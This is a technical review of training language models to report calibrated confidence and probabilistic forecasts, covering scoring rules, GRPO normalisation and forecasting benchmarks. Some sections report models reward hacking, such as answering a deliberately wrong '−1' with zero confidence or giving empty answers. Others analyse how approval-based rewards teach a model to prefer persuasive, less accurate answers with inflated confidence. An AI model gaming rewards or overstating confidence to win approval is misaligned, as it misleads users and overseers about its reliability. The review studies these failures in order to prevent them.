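Honest confidence is the best report under any strictly proper scoring rule, but the second part of the theorem can fail. Suppose the reward is λc − S(s, c), where S is a penalty and λ is the prize for a right answer. Damani and colleagues show that more accurate answers always earn at least as much only if

S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ

for every q. The left side is the extra penalty that a model with confidence q pays if it turns out to be right instead of wrong. When q is low, being right is embarrassing, because the model said it probably wasn't, and the prize has to outweigh the embarrassment. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a prize of 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite prize is enough.

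With a prize of 1, the problem affects many ordinary questions. An honest answer under the log score has an expected reward of q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is negative for any q between zero and about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would therefore earn more by giving one it knows is wrong. A prize of 5 would limit the problem to questions where the model's best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right, but it would also make calibration a smaller part of the reward.

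Damani and colleagues built a small task to see whether a model would find this loophole. A random process picks one of five options on each draw, with fixed probabilities that the model doesn't know. The model sees up to five past draws and has to predict the next. It can also answer "−1", which is always wrong, and report zero confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples with each rule. The model trained with the log score soon answered "−1" nearly every time. Its accuracy and ECE were both 0, because it reported zero confidence in answers that were always wrong. The model trained with the Brier score reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02.

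The loophole was explicit in this task's prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, the log score caused no collapse. The model trained with it had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than the Brier version. An unbounded score therefore risks collapse, though not necessarily on every dataset, and the Brier score avoids that risk with no apparent drawback.

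### What the training achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, to give the model good reason to be unsure about some of them. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the key exactly. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answers from the model trained the ordinary way were right. They tested each version on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six sets of unfamiliar questions in mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

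| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is within the sampling error for a test of 1,000 questions. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar questions, although an ECE of 0.21 is still large. When asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

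The results support the remedy more strongly than the diagnosis. For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and no raters, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and 99.9% on the unfamiliar questions, so it claimed near certainty almost every time. But the same sum is already about 93% for the base model in both cases, so most of the overconfidence predates reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong training seems to have raised average confidence from about 93% to nearly 100%, and even some of that increase may reflect differences in the prompts used to ask the two models for their confidence. On HotpotQA, right-or-wrong training reduced the ECE because accuracy rose more than confidence.

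The comparison between 0.37 and 0.03 also slightly overstates RLCR's advantage, because only the RLCR model had been trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a fairer comparison, and its results were close to RLCR's. On mathematics problems, both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR's clearest advantage over the classifier was in telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, RLCR gave the right one the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier and 50% for chance. RLCR also needs only one model instead of two.

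Changing the reward improved calibration much more than prompting the model to think carefully. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's, and its answers were less than half as long.

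The size of the improvement depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after right-or-wrong training and 0.09 after RLCR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23, and accuracy was again about the same. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the experiments don't show how much a leading model would gain.

### Other rewards for calibration

Some researchers have rewarded calibration alone. Tianyang Xu and colleagues used the Brier score in 2024, and Paul Stangel and colleagues used a version of the log score with a capped penalty in 2025. Damani and colleagues adapted this approach to reasoning models by taking a model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards and training it further on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the reward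 to the analysis and stated confidence but not to the answer, accuracy recovered to 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. The second method is a reasonable option for a developer who already has an accurate model and doesn't want to retrain it from scratch.

Others reward abstention, usually with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". Giving half a point for abstaining is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty at t = 50%, on a different scale. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Accuracy was 62.1%, but the ECE was 0.31, not much better than with the right-or-wrong reward. A model trained with this one threshold only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so it gets no practice in distinguishing 60% from 90%. Damani and colleagues add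 that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them. They tested their own versions of other researchers' methods, so the original designs might do better.

### When "correct" means "approved"

All of these rewards need a way to decide whether an answer is right. In Damani and colleagues' proof, c can be any yes-or-no signal whose probability depends on the answer, such as a match with an answer key or a rater's approval. If c is a rater's approval, the theorem still holds, but the best confidence to state is the probability that the rater will approve.

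Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 60% of the time, and that raters approve every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. The approval rate is then

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68,

and the reward is highest when the model says 68%. A developer who measured calibration against the raters' verdicts would find no error at all. Only a separate answer key would reveal that the model is overconfident by eight points. The gap grows as the questions get harder, because there are more wrong answers to approve by mistake. If the model is right 90% of the time, it will say 92%, but if it is right 30% of the time, it will say 44%.

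Training on approval can also teach the model to choose a less accurate answer. Suppose the model can also give a more persuasive answer, which is right only 50% of the time but wins approval in half of the cases where it is wrong. Raters approve this answer 75% of the time, so with the matching confidence it scores 0.75², or about 0.56, compared with 0.68², or about 0.46, for the more accurate answer. The model learns to give the persuasive answer and to state a confidence of 75%, which is 25 points too high. Rewarding approval without a scoring rule would favour the same answer, so the scoring rule doesn't cause the problem, but it doesn't prevent it either.

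These examples assume that raters don't see the stated confidence. If they see it and it sways them, the reward is no longer proper even for predicting approval. Suppose raters approve 50% of answers given with zero confidence, and the rate rises linearly to 70% for answers given with full confidence. At a stated confidence of s, the approval probability is then 0.5 + 0.2s and the expected reward is s − 0.6s², which is highest when s is about 83%. Raters approve only 67% of answers at that confidence, so the model overstates even its chance of approval. A developer who uses raters' verdicts in this kind of reward should therefore hide the confidence from them.

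Automatic checkers also make mistakes. A program that requires an exact match may reject a correct answer that is worded differently, which would teach the model to be underconfident. If it rejected one in ten right answers and accepted no wrong ones, the model would learn to state 54% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because checking errors can make training unstable. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct, as the raters did in the example above.

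A developer can reduce these errors for most mathematics problems and many factual questions by improving the answer key or the checker, but the question about the bill has no answer key until the vote.

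## The case for rewarding forecasts when events resolve

A developer can use the outcome of the vote to grade both answers about the bill. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) put it in *Future-as-Label*, "Time creates free supervision." The developer can leave the answers ungraded in April, wait until the end of June, and then reward each with its negative Brier score. No rater compares the answers, so a rater's preference for confidence can't affect the reward.

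Training a calibrated forecaster requires both a real outcome and a proper scoring rule. A proper score applied to a rater's verdict only rewards the model for predicting approval, while scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the real outcome rewards certainty. With a proper score and a real outcome, the best forecast is the true probability given what the model could have known when it made the forecast.

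In most of these systems, another language model reads later news and records what happened. This resolver never sees the forecast, so a persuasive answer can't influence it. Its mistakes still do some harm, like those of a faulty answer checker. If it records the wrong outcome 5% of the time, the forecasting model will learn to forecast 86% for events with a true chance of 90%. But the forecasting model can't increase its reward by making those mistakes more common, as it can with raters.

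The main drawback is noise, because an overconfident forecast often gets the better score on a single question. If the true chance is 70%, a 70% forecast's average lead over a 95% forecast reaches twice its standard error after about 54 independent questions. Its lead over a 75% forecast takes about 1,340 questions to reach the same threshold. A developer therefore needs thousands of resolved questions and can't wait months for each batch.

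### Building questions from past events

A model can forecast events that happened after its training data ends, even if people already know the results. A developer can pick a past date, show the model only news published before it, and ask about something that was settled later.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model gets news up to the forecast date, January 15, and the resolver uses articles published afterwards.

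The test questions have to come later than the training questions. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, trains on events that closed before October 20, 2025 and tests on events that first appeared on or after that date. It drops 49 events that were open on both sides of the cutoff. It also keeps all questions about one event in the same set, because training on a question that showed Paris Saint-Germain beat Real Madrid would give away the answer to whether Real Madrid won. The prompts leave out market prices, which the model could otherwise copy.

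Prediction markets are a convenient source of questions with known outcomes, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, see several drawbacks. People write the questions by hand, so there are too few of them, and they are skewed towards American politics and each site's favourite subjects. Most also have yes-or-no answers, so bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by chance and is rewarded.

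Chandak and colleagues instead generated questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, about 745,000 in total. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question, and picked the best remaining question for each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote or discarded those. After dropping questions with numerical answers and some about older events, the researchers had 52,183 left, 7% of the original number.

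The filtering was essential. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaked answers. The new title of the paper's 2026 conference version, *Curating the Future*, refers to this filtering.

### Training on Brier scores

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by their company's software. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random moment between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that day. The model reasoned about the question and stated a probability p. Its reward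 was −(p − y)², where y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer with no readable probability received a reward of −1, the same as a certain forecast that proved wrong.

Training used each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model tended to memorize outcomes instead of learning to forecast. These precautions may not always be necessary. Thinking Machines made two passes over its questions without obvious harm, although most of the improvement came in the first. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

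Turtel and colleagues compared several algorithms. In standard group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several forecasts for one question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A modified version skips the division. A third algorithm, ReMax, subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the average and also skips the division.

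The choice of algorithm had a large effect on the forecasts. Standard GRPO, without further safeguards, produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0 or 1. The modified version put only 7.9% there. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can obscure how large the penalty for a confident mistake should be. In one case, the first model wrote in its reasoning that the chance of Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference was "almost zero", then gave a forecast of exactly zero.

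The modified version instead gave some answers that switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for this and for answers without an explanation. With these penalties and the full set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

A small share of extreme forecasts doesn't guarantee good calibration, since some events are nearly certain. An earlier version of the paper, which used 3,300 test questions, implies an ECE of about 0.10 for modified GRPO after training on 10,000 questions. The untrained model had 0.12 and ReMax had 0.05.

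The published version tested the final model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The model's forecast was the average of seven attempts.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax model, seven forecasts averaged | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A small model trained on outcomes therefore did better than o1, a leading model of late 2024, but the market was still well ahead of both. Part of the small model's lead over o1 came from averaging several forecasts. In the earlier version, a single forecast scored 0.195, the average of seven scored 0.193, and o1 scored 0.197. These scores are too close to separate statistically. The 100,000 generated questions also seem to have added little. Without them, a single ReMax forecast scored 0.197, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

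Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets against the market. The model bought one share when its probability was above the market's price, bet the other way when it was below, and paid an extra cent per bet for costs. It made $52 on $433 of bets. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still profit if, on some questions, it has information that the market price doesn't reflect. The result suggests that the model had some information of this kind, provided that its headlines included no news published after the forecast.

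### Ranked pairs and full scores

Outcomes can also train a model when they are used only to rank forecasts, as Turtel and colleagues did with pairs of forecasts in an earlier experiment. To get two different forecasts per question, they asked the model again up to four times and dropped the question if its answer never changed, which left 9,427 pairs. Training on these pairs improved the DeepSeek model's Brier score from 0.212 to 0.197, about level with GPT-4o's 0.196. A control model trained on randomly ordered pairs stayed at 0.212, so the improvement came from the outcomes.

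The earlier version of the Brier-reward paper compared training on ranked pairs with training on full scores, using ReMax. On the 3,300 test questions, the Brier score was 0.214 for the untrained model, 0.205 for the ranked-pairs model, and 0.197 for the ReMax model. The ranked-pairs model's ECE was also at least 0.035 higher than the ReMax model's. This is consistent with the fact that a forecast can win most of its pairs by exaggerating. But ReMax also kept learning from fresh forecasts as the model changed, while all the ranked pairs came from the untrained model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from discarding the size of the errors.

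### Open-ended questions

A yes-or-no question specifies the event to consider. Chandak and colleagues wanted a model that could also generate possible answers itself, so they used open-ended questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, gives one short answer and a confidence s. Another language model checks the answer against the news, mainly to recognise different forms of the same name. The researchers agreed with these checks in more than 95% of the cases they reviewed.

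They compared three rewards, with c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- accuracy alone, c
- the reward from Damani and colleagues, c − (s − c)², which Chandak and colleagues call a Brier score
- their own combination, 2c − (s − c)², which adds a further point for a right answer.

Rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration. On the validation questions, the model's average score on the second measure was below zero, so it would have scored higher by stating zero confidence every time.

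The second reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but it gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a chance q of being right gets an average reward of q². At a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, barely above the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The combined reward adds a point for a correct answer, which raises the average to q + q², or 0.0525, 21 times as much. That point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting it honestly.

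The models behaved as this calculation suggests. About 40% of the time, the model trained with the second reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, compared with 4% for the model trained with the combined reward. The combined reward led to higher accuracy and an equally good score on the second measure. Damani and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, perhaps because their model could answer about 60% of those questions. Low-probability answers matter more in open-ended forecasting, where even the best guess is often wrong.

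For the final test, Chandak and colleagues used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they hadn't used for training. The models could read up to five excerpts from articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. On the combined measure of accuracy and calibration, the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy and nearly the best combined score.

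The model was less impressive on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but clearly trailed GPT-OSS-120B. Training seems to help mainly with the type of question it uses. In a separate experiment, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely changed the score on open-ended questions (from −0.009 to 0.004), while training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086.

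Training improved some individual forecasts and worsened others, which the averages do not show. Before training, the model wrongly predicted, with 70% confidence, that drivers in Northern Ireland would apply to the DVLA for a replacement licence. After training, it gave the same answer with only 20% confidence. However, it had correctly predicted before training, with 60% confidence, that Zohran Mamdani would be the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York, and after training it predicted Andrew Cuomo with 40% confidence.

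Training improved the model's calibration on three tests that don't involve the future, too. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro test reasoning and academic knowledge. The model may have learned to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, but stating lower probabilities in general would also improve the calibration of a model that started out overconfident. Its forecasts became more consistent with one another as well. On a set of long-range questions, a measure of how much a bettor could win by exploiting contradictions between its probabilities fell by 44%.

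### How much simple recalibration could achieve

Brier scores can improve because a model has more information about which events will happen or because its probabilities are better calibrated given the same information. A developer could improve calibration without retraining the model, by shifting all the forecasts in each bin by that bin's average error. This lowers the Brier score by the squared gap between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. The reduction is at least the square of the expected calibration error (ECE).

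The table applies this to the DeepSeek experiment and two others. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,000 questions with a log-score reward. For their comparison of scoring rules, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions with a Brier reward.

| Model and test | Brier before | Brier after | Improvement | ECE before | Minimum gain from shifting forecasts |
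|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3,300 Polymarket questions | 0.214 | 0.193 | 0.021 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.068 | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 965 questions from news | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.021 | 0.110 | 0.012 |

In each case, a correction using the original model's average errors on the same questions could have produced more than half the improvement. A real correction would have to estimate those errors from other questions, so it would do slightly worse. *Future-as-Label* emphasises that the trained Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. But the larger model had an ECE of 0.19, so the same kind of correction would have lowered its score to about 0.175 or less, slightly better than the trained model's score.

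Besides recalibrating GPT-OSS-120B, training probably made it somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 72% of the time before training and 75% afterwards. Recalibration alone would usually have little effect on this measure. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a direct comparison between training with proper scores and external recalibration, using the same model, data and computing budget.

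These experiments show that training on outcomes improves forecasts, but none of them included a model trained on raters' judgments of the same forecasts. The claim that training on outcomes works better than training on raters' approval therefore still rests mainly on the argument about incentives.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on short-range questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team of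 all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though people dispute them. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted five AI agents among the top ten in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems anchored to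 market prices will move whenever the market overreacts to news. It also says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own small sample of client work.

These standings provide little evidence about the value of training on outcomes. The leading system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its fall 2025 tournament and concluded that, with everyone using leading models, the surrounding software made a much larger difference. At least one successful company, Torchcast, does use models it trained itself alongside commercial ones. But the tournaments don't test the same system with and without outcome training, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of better general models and software. The general models may also have learned from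 resolved forecasts during their own training.

The evidence for outcome training comes from before-and-after tests of the same model, and newer models still benefit. With a Brier reward and 1,024 training questions, Thinking Machines improved Qwen3.8-27B from a Brier score of 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. Always giving the base rate from the training questions would have scored 0.229. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 256 questions and the scores fluctuated during training (Qwen's was back at 0.193 three-quarters of the way through). No published test of this kind appears to cover the strongest closed models. According to the survey, the 14-billion-parameter model's success "suggests, but does not establish" that a better reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

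## Why a proper score can still train an overconfident model

A model can become overconfident without raters, even when it learns from a proper score on real outcomes. The small DeepSeek model that learned from Polymarket outcomes made many extreme forecasts under standard GRPO, though no rater had graded any of them.

A proper score favours honest forecasts only if the training algorithm uses the reward unchanged, and many algorithms alter it before using it.

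### What GRPO does to a score

GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024, compares the model's answers to the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group + ε).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average shows which answers did better than usual, without the separate reward-predicting model that some older algorithms need. The division, or group normalisation, puts all questions on the same scale, so that a question with widely spread rewards doesn't dominate training. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

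Dividing by the spread of the rewards does little harm on a mathematics problem. The correct answer never changes, so a right answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, and the division only affects how much the problem counts relative to others. A forecast question, such as whether a bill will pass, has a random outcome, and the spread of the rewards depends on that outcome. The algorithm therefore divides by one number if the bill passes and another if it fails.

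Suppose the bill's true chance is 70%, and the model gives two forecasts, 70% and 100%.

| Advantage | Bill passes (70% of cases) | Bill fails (30% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70%", without division | −0.045 | +0.255 | +0.045 |
| "100%", without division | +0.045 | −0.255 | −0.045 |
| "70%", with division | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| "100%", with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the honest forecast does better on average. Its lead of 0.51 in 30% of cases contributes 0.153 to the average, while the other forecast's lead of 0.09 in 70% of cases contributes only 0.063. With the division, every win counts the same, so the forecast that wins more often gets the higher average advantage. The division loses the size of each lead, as happens when an accurate rater records only which forecast was better.

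Larger groups don't solve the problem. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster closely around some value m. Over such a short range, the reward is almost a straight line in the forecast p. For the Brier reward, the slope of that line is 2(1 − m) if the event happens and −2m if it doesn't. Weighted by q and 1 − q, the two slopes cancel only when m = q, which is why honesty is the best policy under this score. But the standard deviation of the rewards is the size of the slope times s, the spread of the forecasts. Dividing by it removes the slope and leaves only its sign, so the expected advantage becomes

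(2q − 1)(p − m)/s.

If the event has more than an even chance, the higher forecasts in the group always have the advantage, wherever the group's forecasts lie. The model's forecasts therefore rise towards 100%, as they would under a rater who grades by the absolute distance between forecast and outcome. Switching from the Brier score to the log score wouldn't help, because the division removes the slope of any smooth score.

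### Experiments with known probabilities

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on simulated questions with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own probability of a "yes", and drew one random answer per question. In place of a language model, they used a table that learned which probability, from 1% to 99%, to give for each category. The reward was the log score of that probability against the drawn answer.

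With GRPO, the model learned to say 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it, which was as overconfident as the set-up allowed. Its ECE was 0.239. That is about what one would expect if the true chances were spread evenly, because those between 50% and 100% would average 75%, which is 24 points below 99%.

They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of laboratory experiments to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. The table compares GRPO with three alternatives. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, and PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

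| Algorithm | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy, meaning how often the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, was nearly the same for all four, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. On the gene experiments, GRPO's accuracy and ECE add up to 96%, which suggests that the model was close to certain about almost all its forecasts.

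The evidence that the division causes the overconfidence is unusually clear. The two versions of GRPO differed only in that step, and when Bereket and Leskovec varied other parts of the algorithm in the simulation, the result did not change.

They also explain why the error grows during training. While the model's forecasts are still spread over the whole range, the rewards vary about as much after a "yes" as after a "no", and the division does little harm. Once most forecasts are above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event fails to happen. The algorithm then divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger number than the rewards for it, which makes the forecasts more extreme and the imbalance worse.

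### Sharper, flatter or shifted forecasts

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend this analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the model's rewards when k happens. They prove that, in large groups, normalisation steers the model towards probabilities proportional to

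q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

instead of q(k). The two agree only if the rewards vary equally whatever happens.

With two outcomes and closely grouped forecasts, the formula amounts to multiplying the true odds by the odds implied by the model's current forecast. For an event with a true chance of 70%, this gives the following targets.

| Model's current forecast | Forecast that training favours |
|---|---|
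| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% |

If a model starts at 30%, its first target is 50%, which is too low. The target rises as the model learns and stays above its forecast, so when the model reaches the right answer, the target is 84%.

With three or more outcomes, the distortion can take other forms. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the target is 67%, 20% and 13%, which is too sharp. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target is 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly makes the second outcome the most likely. Ye and colleagues show that forecasts always become sharper when likelier outcomes have less variable rewards, but may otherwise become flatter or shift from one outcome to another.

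The proof holds the evidence fixed and describes the direction of one training step, not the result of a full training run. In practice, the answers in a group may rest on different evidence because the model searches for different articles each time. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect overconfidence, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

Their own system, AlphaBet, is an example. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on an average of almost four dates before it resolved. On each date, it could search a news archive that stopped at that date, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every option. The reward was the negative Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted answers and without group normalisation.

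On 230 later events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 42% to 51%. (This version of the score sums the squared errors for all options and runs from 0 to 2.) Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools and a high reasoning setting, scored 0.624. A version of AlphaBet that saw only one date per event scored 0.668. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because training didn't reward the notes for improving later forecasts. The trained model was still well behind the market's probabilities.

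To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions the same articles. The trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06, and still better by 0.035 when neither version had any articles. Using the articles that the trained version found improved the score by less, between 0.011 and 0.016, whichever version read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and part of it from better default probabilities.

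They also trained versions with group normalisation. When the reward was the log score, the Brier score was 0.779 with normalisation and 0.687 without it. The normalised version was worse than the untrained model, even though it was trained with a proper score and real outcomes. When the reward was the Brier score, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673, but roughly half of that gap came from invalid answers, which the normalised version gave far more often. Among valid answers, normalisation mainly harmed calibration, by making forecasts too sharp, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

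### Noise from single outcomes

Without the division, each outcome still depends on luck. A 70% event resolves as either 100% or 0%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. In principle, this random error should slow learning without pushing forecasts in a particular direction.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding each forecast with its Brier score against the actual result made the model's calibration worse. They blame this on the reward, which pulled the model towards whichever result had occurred, and on training, which also spoiled the model's written reasoning.

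The reasoning suffers because reinforcement learning normally changes the probability of every word the model wrote, including the argument before the forecast. Suppose a model gives a poor argument for a 95% chance that a team will win, and the team wins. Training then makes both the argument and the number more likely. If a similar team loses the next game, training makes arguments for the opposite view more likely. Singh and colleagues report that the reasoning became incoherent. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the related risk that a model learns to explain the result instead of stating beliefs that the evidence supported at the time.

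Singh and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing the actual result with a historical win rate. If teams in a comparable situation had won 70% of the time, the model received the highest reward for forecasting 70%, whatever happened in that game. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model forecast without reasoning, or let it reason but used a gradient mask to exclude the reasoning from the update, so that training adjusted only the forecast.

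The model, trained on historical win rates and without written reasoning, was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model without that training. The mask preserved reasoning that actually led to the forecast. Although the trained model was better calibrated than the general model, it had the same Brier score as that model and a simple statistical table. The training had taught it to report win rates accurately, which a table can also do. The market was still slightly ahead because it had live information about the game.

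Historical rates also need many comparable cases. With 100 past games in the same situation, the standard error of a 70% win rate is 4.6 points, a tenth of the noise in a single result. Football has many such cases, but a developer might find only a few bills that resemble the one in April. Including less similar bills would reduce the noise but introduce a bias, because those bills may have had different chances of passing.

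Other experiments show that single outcomes can train a calibrated model. Bereket and Leskovec's versions without the division learned from one random answer per question. Turtel and colleagues also left out the division when they compared five proper scoring rules on news questions. Training on single outcomes reduced ECE from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.095. AlphaBet also learned from single outcomes, and its training updated the model's reasoning along with its forecasts, so updating the reasoning doesn't always ruin a forecaster.

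*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) provides a weaker example. The researchers trained a model to search the web and forecast about 2,100 Polymarket questions, and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Both figures leave out questions that the model declined to answer, which were 21% of the total before training and almost none afterwards, so they cover somewhat different sets of questions. Better calibration did not make the forecasts useful, since the trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always saying 50%. The questions were hard, though, because the researchers had hidden the market's price and chosen questions that traders considered open.

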